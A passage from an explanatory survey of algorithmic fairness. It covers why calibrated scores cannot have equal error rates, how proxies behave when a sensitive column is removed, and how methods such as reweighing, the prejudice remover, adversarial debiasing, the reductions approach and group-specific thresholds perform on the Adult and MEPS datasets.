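Flexibility also helps with many overlapping groups. According to *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), earlier work showed that repeatedly correcting a model's scores for such groups lowers the squared error but makes the model more complex. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, found that models trained on incomplete labels were often less calibrated. Adult and MEPS have a label for every person, so this problem doesn't arise in the standard tests.

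### Why calibrated scores cannot have equal error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, but her central equation applies to any yes/no prediction:

FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here b is the group's base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who have the favourable label. In the example, PPV is 0.7 for both sexes. If the model also had a true positive rate of 0.70 for both, the equation would give a false positive rate of 0.13 for men and 0.04 for women. So if two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their true and false positive rates cannot both be equal, except in trivial cases such as a model whose flags are never wrong.

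Chouldechova also points out that calibrated scores do not guarantee equally reliable flags. If the threshold is 0.5, and one group's scores above it cluster near 0.6 while the other's cluster near 0.9, the second group's flags will be right more often.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove the impossibility result that Bellamy and colleagues cite. It applies to the scores themselves, with no threshold, and concerns three conditions:

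- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People with the favourable label have the same average score in both groups.
- People without it have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The reason takes a few lines. Let s₁ be the average score of people with the favourable label and s₀ the average score of those without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

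b = b × s₁ + (1 − b) × s₀, which rearranges to b/(1 − b) = s₀/(1 − s₁).

If two groups have the same s₁ and s₀, the right-hand side is the same for both, and so is the base rate. The only exception is perfect prediction, where s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0. In the example, s₁ is 0.53 for men and 0.38 for women, and s₀ is 0.20 for men and 0.08 for women.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that scores can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof covers every way of assigning scores, including human judgement, but it applies only when all three conditions are required. A researcher who gives up calibration can still equalise error rates.

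Ordinary training already favours calibration, so fairness goals related to calibration should reduce accuracy only slightly. An experiment on the Californian part of ACSIncome, the newer income task, is consistent with this. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) calibrated a logistic regression separately for men and women, then chose decisions meant to make predictions equally reliable for both groups. Accuracy averaged 0.8167 over 100 splits, compared with 0.8190 without the constraint.

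### What happens when the sex or race column is deleted

If a model has no sex column, its best score for people with features x is an average over the men and women who share them:

q(x) = P(man | x) × q(x, man) + P(woman | x) × q(x, woman)

When x includes "Husband", the probability that the person is a man is practically 1, and the score doesn't change. In Adult, 60% of men have this value. Guessing that husbands are men and everyone else is a woman would be right for about 74% of people, compared with 67% for always guessing "man".

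Deleting the sex column changes the scores when the other features reveal little about sex. Suppose equal numbers of unmarried men and women have the same job and hours, and 40% of the men and 30% of the women have high incomes. Without the column, the model gives them all a score of 0.35, which is too low for the men and too high for the women. This narrows the gap only by making the scores less accurate for both sexes.

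Proxies for race in MEPS are less obvious. The toolkit's version includes race as an input, and no other column identifies it as directly as "Husband" identifies a man. But region, poverty category and type of insurance are related to race in the United States, and a model can combine them to infer it. Poverty and insurance probably also affect how often people see a doctor, so a model would use them even if they had no link to race. A researcher can train a second classifier on the remaining columns to measure how well they predict race.

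Experiments on Adult show that large gaps remain without the sex column. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, trained a random forest without it:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High earners missed | 0.388 ± 0.026 | 0.448 ± 0.064 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 0.111 ± 0.011 | 0.033 ± 0.008 |

The gap in false positive rates is far larger than its margin of error, but the gap in missed high earners could be due to chance. Rivas and Frank's logistic regression also had no sex column. Neither study reports the same model with the column restored, so these results show that the gaps remain without the column, but not how much removing it narrows them.

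### Other causes of error gaps

Unequal base rates are not the only reason a model makes more mistakes of one kind for one group. Chen and colleagues divide each group's expected error into three parts:

group error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. Bias, in the statistical sense, is error that occurs because the chosen type of model cannot fit the true pattern, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Variance is error that depends on which training sample was drawn.

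Recording more about people reduces noise, a more flexible model reduces bias, and more training data reduces variance. If noise differs between groups, equalising their expected errors requires either better information or deliberately worse predictions for some people.

**Sample size.** Women make up a third of Adult, so a model has fewer examples of women than of men to learn from. When Chen and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model missed fell by 40%. By fitting curves to these results, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 0.04, and a gap of about 0.08 in false positive rates. Training a separate model for each sex increased errors for both, because each model had less data. A shortage of examples is less likely to explain the disparities in MEPS, where non-white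 people probably make up at least half of the rows.

**Noise.** Chen and colleagues used three methods to estimate the lowest possible error rate on Adult, and all three gave higher estimates for men. The estimates are unreliable, since one method puts the men's rate at no more than 0.04 and another at no less than 0.10. Higher noise for men also fits their base rate, which is closer to 50%.

**Missing features.** The forest's average squared error was 0.13 for men and 0.06 for women. Predicting the base rate for each person's sex would produce errors of about 0.21 and 0.10, so the features remove roughly 40% of the error for both. Overall, the features seem about equally informative for men and women.

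They may be less so within some occupations. Among executives and managers, the forest missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features explain more of the variation in pay among male managers than among female managers, and that finer job categories could help. Different base rates could also explain the gap. If a much larger share of male managers have high incomes, accurate scores would put more of the men above the threshold, as in the invented example.

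**Biased labels.** The decomposition treats the recorded label as the truth, so it cannot detect errors in the label. Suppose a quarter of white people and a quarter of non-white people need a lot of care, but half of the non-white people in need never reach ten visits because they can't get appointments. If everyone else in need reaches ten visits and nobody without that need does, the recorded rates of high use are 25% for white people and 12.5% for non-white people. A perfectly calibrated model would then give non-white people scores half as high on average, and more data or a more flexible model would only reproduce the error more closely. Every measure computed from the labels would treat not flagging the people who went without care as correct.

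### One threshold for everyone

Some researchers argue that a fair rule gives the same decision to people with the same probability of the outcome, whatever their group, and that unequal error rates are the wrong concern. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) measures how far a classifier departs from this rule. It defines the classifier's degree of infra-marginality as the share of people whose decision differs from the one they would get from applying a single threshold to everyone's true probability.

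The model in the invented example has no infra-marginality, although it finds 70% of high-earning men and only 50% of high-earning women. To find 70% of high-earning women without changing its decisions for men, it would have to flag about 360 women who score 0.06 but not 700 men who score 0.13. A defender of the single threshold would call this unfair to those men, who are about twice as likely as those women to have a high income.

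However, these probabilities depend on what the survey recorded. Better information about women's jobs might have separated the 55 high-earning women in the low-scoring group from the rest of that group. A single threshold treats people equally given the available features, even if those features describe one group less well.

Biswas and colleagues prove that infra-marginality differs from a classifier's error rate by at most δ, and they conclude that accurate classifiers have little infra-marginality. δ is the average distance between people's true probabilities and the yes/no decisions that a single threshold would give them. But δ is 0.13 in the example, so a classifier with a 15% error rate could have an infra-marginality from 0.02 to 0.28.

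A mitigation method was applied to both datasets with increasingly strong fairness constraints. On MEPS, pushing towards demographic parity changed nearly 70% of the accuracy-maximising classifier's decisions in both racial groups. On Adult, requiring flags to be wrong equally often for men and women changed nearly half the decisions and made flags less reliable for both sexes.

These numbers probably reflect the method more than the goal of parity. The toolkit's logistic regression on MEPS flags about 46% of white people and 19% of non-white people, so flagging another 27% of non-white people would achieve parity without changing any decision for white people.

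Infra-marginality is also hard to measure here because nobody knows the true probabilities in Adult or MEPS. Biswas and colleagues substituted an ordinary classifier's estimates. Their measure therefore partly reflects how far a constrained model departs from an unconstrained one, so constraining a model almost inevitably increases it. When they removed education and then race from the Adult features, low error still went with low infra-marginality, but they again used a trained model as the benchmark.

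### Shortcut or accurate reflection?

Du and colleagues instead describe the disparities as the result of shortcut learning, in which a neural network relies on the correlation between sex and income rather than on information relevant to the task, and so amplifies the bias in the data.

Their evidence comes from a network trained on Adult with ordinary cross-entropy. The first layer turns each person's features into 50 numbers, which the later layers turn into a prediction. The researchers trained one linear classifier to predict sex from the 50 numbers and another to imitate the later layers. Each classifier's weights can be read as a direction in the space of the 50 numbers, the first towards "male" and the second towards "high income".

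The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.272, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. After the researchers retrained the later layers with their mitigation method, the similarity fell to 0.075.

The probe shows that information associated with being male pushed the network's predictions towards high income, but not that the push was stronger than the data justify. Men in Adult have high incomes more often, and the correlation between being male and having a high income is about 0.22 in the labels, so the directions for being male and for high income could also partly align in an accurate model. The correlation can't be compared directly with the cosine similarity of 0.272, because they are different quantities. That similarity is also not very large, since two random directions in 50 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.14, positive or negative.

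Du and colleagues also report gaps in scores between people with the same true label, using a version of the network they deliberately made more biased. Among high earners in Adult, men's scores were 0.078 higher on average than women's. Among high users in MEPS, white people's scores were 0.128 higher on average than non-white people's. But in the invented example, where every score is correct, high-earning men score 0.15 higher on average than high-earning women. Such a gap is therefore not evidence of a shortcut, and neither is a parity ratio that is lower in the predictions than in the labels.

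Calibration is a better test of whether a model gives sex more weight than the data justify. If it did, women's scores would be too low, and more than 40% of the women who scored 0.4 would have high incomes. Liu and colleagues found no clear sign of this in logistic regression on Adult, which supports the view that such models reflect the recorded data fairly accurately. Du and colleagues do not report calibration by group, so their results don't show whether the same is true of their network.

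Even a calibrated model may depend on a pattern that holds only in the data it was trained on. A random split of Adult cannot reveal this, because the income gap between men and women is the same in the training and test rows. A model that uses "Husband" as a sign of high income will do well on both. Testing it on people from a later decade, when more wives had high incomes of their own, would show whether the scores were still accurate for women.

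## Reducing disparity by changing the data or the training objective

Ordinary training on Adult or MEPS gives scores that follow each group's base rate. To get different scores, a researcher has to change the training data or minimise something other than plain cross-entropy. The best-known methods of both kinds date from 2012 to 2018, and researchers still test new methods against them.

### Reweighing

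Reweighing keeps every record and label but makes some people count more than others in the loss. Kamiran and Calders describe it in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2012), along with blunter methods such as "massaging", which changes some people's labels. Each person gets the weight

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

The numerator is the share of the data that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. In Adult, 33.2% of people are women and 23.9% have high incomes, so high-earning women would make up 7.9% of the data if sex and income were unrelated. They make up only 3.6%, so each gets a weight of 2.19.

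| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-earning women | 1,769 | 2.19 | 3,874 |
| Other women | 14,423 | 0.85 | 12,318 |
| High-earning men | 9,918 | 0.79 | 7,813 |
| Other men | 22,732 | 1.09 | 24,837 |

The weighted numbers of women and men are the same as before, but now 23.9% of each group has a high income.

On MEPS, IBM's toolkit multiplies these weights by the survey weights. For panel 19, this raises the ratio of base rates in the training data from 0.482 to 1. The toolkit's two models then give these results on the test set:

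| | Balanced accuracy | Parity ratio | Equal opportunity difference | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.776 | 0.426 | −0.223 | −0.206 |
| Logistic regression, reweighed | 0.754 | 0.752 | −0.004 | −0.015 |
| Random forest | 0.764 | 0.486 | −0.114 | −0.139 |
| Random forest, reweighed | 0.759 | 0.569 | −0.061 | −0.084 |

Reweighing nearly eliminates the logistic regression's odds gaps and lowers its balanced accuracy by 0.022. The parity ratio is still below 0.8, and the forest improves much less.

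#### Why balanced weights leave unequal predictions

The weights balance the training data, but the people in the test set still have different base rates, so even a model with equal error rates for both groups will flag more white people. The remaining gap in selection rates is

(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR).

If a quarter of white people and an eighth of non-white people are high users, the difference in base rates is 0.125. For the reweighed logistic regression, TPR − FPR is about 0.51 (twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1). Even with equal error rates, the two groups' positive prediction rates would differ by about 0.064, most of the published gap of 0.087. Reweighing has brought this model close to equalised odds, but not to parity.

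The decision threshold also limits the effect. If an accurate model of Adult has the sex column, training it on the reweighed data multiplies a person's predicted odds of a high income by the ratio of the two weights for their sex. For someone whose true probability of a high income is q, the odds go from q/(1 − q) to about 2.56 times that for women (2.19/0.85) and about 0.72 times that for men (0.79/1.09). With a threshold of 0.5, the reweighed model makes the same decisions as an ordinary accurate model with a threshold of 0.28 for women and 0.58 for men.

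Reweighing thus works much like setting a separate threshold for each group, and it changes decisions only for people whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds. It would change no decisions in the invented example used earlier to explain calibrated scores, because everyone there scores either 0.7 or at most 0.13.

The forest probably improves less because it uses the race column less. Logistic regression has a coefficient for race, and training adjusts it until each group's average score matches its weighted base rate. Training a forest does not enforce this match, and each split can use only a random selection of the 138 columns. Where a tree has not separated white from non-white people, the extra weight on non-white high users and the reduced weight on white high users partly cancel.

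#### Deleting selected records

A researcher can also remove people from the training data. *AIM* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives each person a bias score, which is high if similar people in the other group tend to have the opposite label. The comparison gives less weight to people whose label is unusual for their group. On Adult, the method then deletes the low-earning women with the highest scores, whose male counterparts mostly have high incomes.

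A neural network trained on the remaining records had an equalised odds gap between the sexes of 0.073, down from 0.116 before the deletion, and an accuracy of 0.837, down from 0.844. The original gap had a standard deviation of 0.056 across five test folds, so the improvement is uncertain. An advantage over reweighing is that a person can inspect the deleted records and disagree with the choice.

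### Learned fair representations

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replace each person's features with a new description that hides the person's group. The method learns a small set of prototypes, which are artificial people with typical combinations of features. It describes each real person by a set of probabilities M₁, M₂, …, one for each prototype, with higher probabilities for closer prototypes. Training minimises

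loss = A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y + A_z × L_z.

- L_x is the squared error from rebuilding the person's original features out of the prototypes.
- L_y is the cross-entropy from predicting the label out of the prototypes.
- L_z compares the groups. For each prototype, it takes the difference between the women's average probability and the men's, ignores the sign, and adds up the results.

The researcher chooses the three A values. If L_z reaches zero, men and women are spread over the prototypes in the same proportions. Each prototype has its own score, and a person's score is the average of the prototype scores, weighted by the person's probability of belonging to each prototype. The average score is therefore the same for both sexes.

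Two groups can have the same average score and still receive different decisions. If every woman scores 0.3, while 30% of men score 0.9 and the rest score 0.04, both groups average about 0.3, but a threshold of 0.5 flags only men.

The 2013 experiments included Adult's 45,222 complete rows. In later tests by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, the method performed poorly on Adult. Accuracy fell from 0.844 to 0.808, and the equalised odds gap by sex rose from 0.116 to 0.135, with a standard deviation of 0.153 across folds. By race, the gap narrowed from 0.096 to 0.068, but accuracy fell to 0.803. The method aims at parity, so other measures would suit it better than an odds gap, but such variation across folds would be a problem for any use.

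### The prejudice remover

The prejudice remover, which Toshihiro Kamishima and co-authors published in 2012, leaves the data alone and adds a penalty to the loss of a logistic regression:

loss = cross-entropy + η × I(prediction; group)

I is the mutual information, which measures how much a prediction reveals about the person's group:

I = Σ P(group, prediction) × log[P(prediction | group) / P(prediction)]

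The sum runs over both groups and both predictions. It is zero when the groups have equal rates of favourable prediction, so the penalty favours demographic parity. The full method also includes a standard penalty on large coefficients.

Suppose a model's scores average 0.25 for men and 0.06 for women, with equal numbers of each. The mutual information is then about 0.037. IBM's toolkit sets η to 25 in its MEPS example, which would make the penalty 0.92, more than the cross-entropy of a model that gives everyone a score of 0.5.

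With this strong penalty, the parity ratio on MEPS panel 19 is 0.841, which passes the four-fifths test, but balanced accuracy is only 0.688, compared with 0.776 for the ordinary logistic regression. The equal opportunity difference is +0.148, so the model correctly identifies non-white high users more often than white ones. This gap is two thirds the size of the original and in the opposite direction. The model still wrongly flags white people more often, by about 4 percentage points. The two gaps partly cancel in the average odds difference, which is only +0.052.

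The same thing seems to happen on Adult. When Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) ran the prejudice remover as a comparison method in *FAIRSPLIT*, it reduced the parity gap by sex from 0.194 to 0.036, but the true positive gap grew from 0.093 to 0.247.

They report only the size of the gap, but its direction probably reversed. If 300 of 1,000 men and 110 of 1,000 women have high incomes, and a model flags 200 people of each sex, it can find at most two thirds of the high-earning men but could find every high-earning woman. A method that strongly favors equal selection rates on this data will therefore tend to go past equal opportunity and find a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men.

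### Adversarial training

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models against each other. The predictor estimates the label, and the adversary tries to work out the person's group from the predictor's output. The two objectives are

adversary: minimise L(guessed group, true group)

predictor: minimise L(prediction, label) − β × L(guessed group, true group)

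L is usually cross-entropy. Because of the minus sign, the predictor's loss falls when the adversary predicts the group poorly. Training alternates between the two models, and a larger β gives more weight to making the group hard to predict.

The adversary's inputs determine the fairness goal. If it receives only the prediction, the goal is demographic parity. If it also receives the true label, the goal is equalised odds, because the prediction must then reveal nothing about the group beyond what the label already reveals. In the version that Du and colleagues use for comparison, the adversary is instead given the output of the network's early layers.

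Published results on Adult vary widely. Liu, Qiu and colleagues found that adversarial training barely changed accuracy (0.841, against 0.844 for the ordinary network) or the equalised odds gap between the sexes (0.117, against 0.116). Shkabrii and colleagues found much larger changes, with the parity gap falling from 0.194 to 0.061 but the true positive gap rising from 0.093 to 0.218.

Part of the disagreement comes from how each study chose its settings. Shkabrii and colleagues chose the setting with the smallest parity gap among those that kept at least 95% of the ordinary model's average precision on validation data. Average precision measures how well scores rank high earners above everyone else. Liu, Qiu and colleagues mainly studied individual fairness in this comparison.

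The method is also unstable. In Shkabrii and colleagues' five runs, the parity gap had a standard deviation of 0.057, almost as large as the gap itself. Du and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced disparities effectively but lost more accuracy than their own method. They also describe adversarial training as unstable, especially on images. A single run on Adult is therefore weak evidence for or against the method.

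### The reductions approach

Alekh Agarwal and co-authors proposed the reductions approach in 2018. It sets a limit on the disparity and looks for the most accurate classifier within it. For demographic parity on Adult, the problem is

minimise error, subject to |SR(men) − SR(women)| ≤ ε.

Here ε is the largest gap in selection rates (SR) that the researcher will accept. The method turns the limit into a price. If the model flags men more often, it minimises

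error + λ × [SR(men) − SR(women) − ε].

The penalty weight, λ, rises as long as the gap exceeds ε. For any fixed λ, flagging a woman lowers the total slightly and flagging a man raises it slightly. Minimizing the total is then an ordinary classification problem in which some mistakes count more than others, so any learning algorithm that accepts weights can solve it. The method alternates between training a classifier and updating λ. It produces a collection of classifiers and picks one at random for each decision. Two people with identical records can therefore get different answers, which would be hard to defend to the person who was turned down.

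As with reweighing, the effect on an accurate model that knows each person's sex is to create two thresholds. With N people in total, they are

women: ½ × (1 − λN/N_women)

men: ½ × (1 + λN/N_men)

On Adult, a λ of 0.1 gives thresholds of 0.35 for women and 0.57 for men.

Sharma and colleagues compared this approach with several others on Adult:

| | Accuracy | True positive gap | False positive gap |
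|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Reductions approach | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Boundary-distance penalty | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The reductions approach removes most of both gaps and lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. But the ordinary network's true positive gap of 0.34 is about three times the usual figure for Adult. A typical Adult model has much less disparity to remove, so a researcher starting from a standard baseline would probably see smaller improvements.

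The last row is Sharma and colleagues' own method. It concerns recourse, meaning how much a rejected person would have to change to get a favourable prediction. The loss is

cross-entropy + λ_F × |D_women − D_men| + λ_R / D_all.

D_women and D_men are each group's average distance from the decision boundary, counting people who already have a favourable prediction as zero. D_all is the average distance for everyone. The last term makes it harder to flip decisions with small changes to the inputs. The method approximates distance by the difference between the network's raw outputs for "yes" and "no", which is quick to compute.

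On MEPS, this penalty reduced the racial gap in true positive rates from 0.104 to 0.035 and lowered accuracy from 0.848 to 0.838. Flagging nobody would give an accuracy of about 0.83, so the penalty removed roughly half of the network's advantage over that baseline.

### Representation neutralisation

The methods above that change a network's training generally retrain the whole network. Du and colleagues retrain only its upper layers, on the theory that the lower layers can keep information about sex or race as long as the upper layers do not use it. The procedure has five steps:

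1. Train an ordinary network with cross-entropy. On MEPS, its first layer (the encoder) turns each person's 138 columns into 50 numbers, z.
2. Freeze the encoder so that it cannot change any further.
3. Pair each person with a randomly chosen person who has the same label but belongs to the other group, and average their numbers: z = (z₁ + z₂)/2.
4. Average the scores that the original network gave the two people: p = (p₁ + p₂)/2.
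5. Retrain the upper layers to output p when they receive z.

The retraining loss is

[c(z) − p]² + α × Σ |c(λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂) − c(z)|.

Here c is the upper part of the network. The second term penalises changes in the score between the midpoint of a pair and points closer to one of its members, with λ set to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A larger α makes the network less likely to treat the two people differently.

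Before averaging the scores, the method softens them by dividing the network's raw outputs by a "temperature", which is 5 on MEPS. A score of 0.88 becomes 0.60, and a score of 0.12 becomes 0.40. The finished model scores a new person using that person's own numbers, without averaging and without requiring the person's group.

On MEPS, the summed odds gap shrank from −0.210 to −0.099, and accuracy fell from 0.862 to 0.839. On Adult, five runs with different random seeds averaged an accuracy of 0.814 and a summed odds gap of −0.049. The gap had a standard deviation of 0.005, so the method is much steadier across seeds than adversarial training.

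#### A smaller gap, or fewer people flagged?

The retrained network's accuracy of 0.839 is worrying because flagging nobody would give an accuracy of about 0.83. Retraining removed roughly two thirds of the original network's advantage over that baseline.

The method could have narrowed the gap partly by flagging fewer people. For example, two high users might have original scores of 0.7 and 0.2, with only the first above a threshold of 0.5. Softening changes the scores to 0.54 and 0.43, which average 0.49. The upper layers therefore learn to score the midpoint of this pair just below the threshold.

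An earlier section used an invented network to show how an odds gap of −0.21 and a parity ratio of 0.866 could occur together, if the ratio actually counts predictions of low use. A second invented network, for the same 1,000 white and 1,000 non-white people, comes close to the published results after neutralisation:

| | Before, white | Before, non-white | After, white | After, non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
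| High users | 250 | 125 | 250 | 125 |
| High users found | 125 | 44 | 56 | 15 |
| Wrongly flagged | 55 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Predicted low use | 820 | 947 | 940 | 976 |

The summed odds gap is now −0.10, accuracy has fallen by about 0.023, and the low-use ratio is 940/976, or 0.963. Du and colleagues report a ratio of 0.964 in two tables and 0.936 in a third, apparently for the same model. Judged by the odds gap and the ratio, the invented network is much fairer, but it finds 15 of the 125 non-white high users, down from 44.

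The counts were chosen to fit the published measures, so they show only that this could have happened. Selection rates or separate true positive rates for each group would show whether it did.

#### Guessing each person's group

Step 3 needs to know who belongs to which group. Du and colleagues avoid this by training a second network that is deliberately more biased, with the loss

(1 − p^q)/q,

where p is the probability given to the true label. When q is close to zero, this is almost the same as cross-entropy. Larger values give more influence to people whom the network already predicts well. With the MEPS setting of q = 0.6, the pull of someone with p = 0.9 is multiplied by 0.94, and that of someone with p = 0.1 by only 0.25. The network therefore learns the easy patterns and largely ignores the exceptions.

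The method then estimates each person's group from the biased network's confidence. Among true high users, it assigns those with high scores to the privileged group and those with low scores to the unprivileged group. Among everyone else, it assigns those the network most confidently predicts to be low users to the unprivileged group.

These guesses must often be wrong. A white high user with few recorded illnesses will also get a low score, and the method will label that person non-white. To see how much the guesses matter, Du and colleagues repeated the MEPS experiment with other group labels and the same settings:

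| | Accuracy | Summed odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.862 | −0.210 |
| Deliberately biased network | 0.860 | −0.249 |
| Neutralised, random groups | 0.856 | −0.163 |
| Neutralised, groups guessed from the ordinary network | 0.842 | −0.128 |
| Neutralised, groups guessed from the biased network | 0.839 | −0.099 |

Random labels achieved about two fifths of the full reduction with about a quarter of the accuracy loss. Du and colleagues attribute this to the many random pairs that still contain one white and one non-white person. Another possible reason is that softening and averaging pull scores together regardless of who is in the pair. Better guesses narrow the gap further, but they lose more accuracy for each extra bit of narrowing than random labels did.

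Using the recorded groups improved the results by about 10% on average across the datasets tested. The version that uses guessed groups still needs some recorded ones, because the researchers weigh fairness against accuracy on validation data to choose the confidence cutoff for splitting people.

Du and colleagues also applied neutralisation after other fairness methods. When they first trained the MEPS encoder with a penalty on the odds gap, the final gap shrank to −0.049 and accuracy to 0.834. When they started with an adversarially trained encoder, the gap was −0.085 and accuracy was 0.826, no better than the accuracy from flagging nobody.

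### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Many older methods build in one definition of fairness. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, let the user combine eight. Their loss is

cross-entropy − λ × (w₁R₁ + … + w₈R₈).

Each R is a ratio of the unprivileged group's scores to the privileged group's. Some ratios compare whole groups, and others compare only people with similar qualifications, which on MEPS means similar physical health scores. Half of the ratios cover only people whose true label is favourable, and the rest cover everyone. The user sets the weights w, so a public health official and a hospital could negotiate over them.

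An ordinary network on MEPS had an accuracy of about 0.866, and its ratios for everyone were between 0.50 and 0.56. Training for one goal at a time with λ = 2 gave these results:

| Goal | Ratio reached | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average scores for both groups | 0.96 | 0.846 |
| Equal average scores among true high users | 0.98 | 0.860 |
| Equal scores for high users with similar physical health | 0.91 | 0.823 |

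Equalising scores among true high users reduced accuracy only a little, as expected, because this goal does not conflict with the groups' different base rates. The third goal reduced accuracy much more, to slightly below that of flagging nobody. A 50–50 compromise between the first and third goals gave ratios of 0.93 and 0.81 with an accuracy of 0.851.

Similar average scores do not guarantee similar decisions here either. As written, the loss also keeps falling when a ratio rises above 1, so a large enough λ could reverse the disparity.

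FairSplit, the method that Shkabrii and colleagues propose, addresses a weakness of adversarial training. That method tries to erase group information from a network, whereas FairSplit gives the information somewhere else to go. It divides the numbers inside the network into a "Fair Space", which the final layer uses for prediction, and a "Sensitive Space", which it ignores. The loss is

cross-entropy + compression + ρ_f × H(fair, group) − ρ_s × H(sensitive, group).

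H measures statistical dependence and is zero when two quantities are unrelated. Training on this loss therefore moves information about sex out of the Fair Space and into the Sensitive Space. The compression term gives people with the same label similar values in the Fair Space and people of the same group similar values in the Sensitive Space. After each training step, the method assigns every internal number to the space it fits better, so the researcher does not have to choose the sizes of the two spaces in advance.

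On Adult, the method seems to solve the overshooting problem:

| By sex | Parity gap | True positive gap | Largest parity gap at any threshold | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.194 | 0.093 | 0.366 | 0.767 |
| Adversarial training | 0.061 | 0.218 | 0.167 | 0.728 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.036 | 0.247 | 0.191 | 0.745 |
| FairSplit | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.198 | 0.729 |

The first two columns look too good for a dataset whose base rates differ by almost 20 percentage points. The paper's equalised odds figure implies that the false positive gap is also only about 0.001. A model can have such small gaps on all three measures only if its decisions barely distinguish high earners from other people. The base rates and published gaps imply that this model's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by at most about 0.10 for men and 0.18 for women. For Rivas and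 Frank's ordinary logistic regression, the difference was about 0.5 for both groups.

The likely reason, which Shkabrii and colleagues mention, is that FairSplit's scores on Adult cluster in a narrow range below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag very few people of either sex. The third column avoids this problem by using the maximum over all thresholds, and there FairSplit does slightly worse than the prejudice remover and adversarial training. The researchers attribute FairSplit's high figure to the clustering, but this maximum depends only on how the scores rank people, not on how close together the scores are.

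FairSplit's clearer improvement is that it can handle several groups and several labels, while the prejudice remover, as tested, works only with two of each. On face images with three racial groups and three age classes, FairSplit reduced the largest parity gap from 0.279 to 0.126. On Adult, a researcher could use it to keep the five recorded race categories separate.

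## Reducing disparity by changing the decision thresholds

Reweighing and the reductions approach change how a model is trained, but on an accurate model both have much the same effect as setting a separate decision threshold for each group. A researcher can also set those thresholds directly. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed keeping a trained model's scores and choosing the thresholds that meet a fairness goal with the fewest or least serious errors. The method needs only each person's score, group and true label, so it works with any model that produces scores.

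### Finding two thresholds

Suppose a model gives these scores to 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The scores are accurate, so 60% of the people who score 0.6 have high incomes.

| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 240 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 520 | 860 |

A single threshold of 0.5 flags 240 men and 60 women. To equalise these numbers, a researcher can raise the men's threshold, lower the women's, or do both. Changing the decisions for people with scores closest to 0.5 reduces accuracy the least, because those predictions are the least certain. Thresholds of 0.65 for men and 0.35 for women flag 140 people of each sex.

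As a result, 100 men lose a favourable prediction and 80 women gain one. Of these 180 changes, 108 are new errors, because 60 of the men have high incomes and 48 of the women do not. The other 72 correct earlier errors, so the model makes 36 more errors overall. The table compares this rule with two others, which are explained below.

| | One threshold | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
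|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men flagged | 240 | 140 | 240 | 240 |
| Women flagged | 60 | 140 | 123 | 156 |
| High-earning men found (of 292) | 170 | 110 | 170 | 170 |
| High-earning women found (of 119) | 44 | 76 | 69 | 69 |
| Other men wrongly flagged (of 708) | 70 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Other women wrongly flagged (of 881) | 16 | 64 | 54 | 87 |
| Accuracy | 85.9% | 84.1% | 85.2% | 83.6% |

Parity more than closes the gap in the share of high earners found, as it did for the prejudice remover on Adult. The model now finds 64% of high-earning women and 38% of high-earning men. Equal opportunity requires a smaller change, since the researcher can leave the men's threshold unchanged and flag 63 of the 80 women who score 0.4. Real scores rarely tie like this, so a slightly lower threshold for women would normally be enough.

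Reject-option classification, one of the methods reviewed in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), changes decisions only in an uncertain band around the threshold. If it gave the favourable outcome to women and the unfavourable outcome to men with scores between 0.35 and 0.65, it would make the same 180 changes as the parity rule.

One objection is that these rules treat people with equal scores differently. The parity rule rejects a man who scores 0.6 and accepts a woman who scores 0.4, although he is more likely to have a high income. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017), Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley reply that separate thresholds at least preserve the ranking within each group. They add that researchers can require that no member of the disadvantaged group loses a favourable decision.

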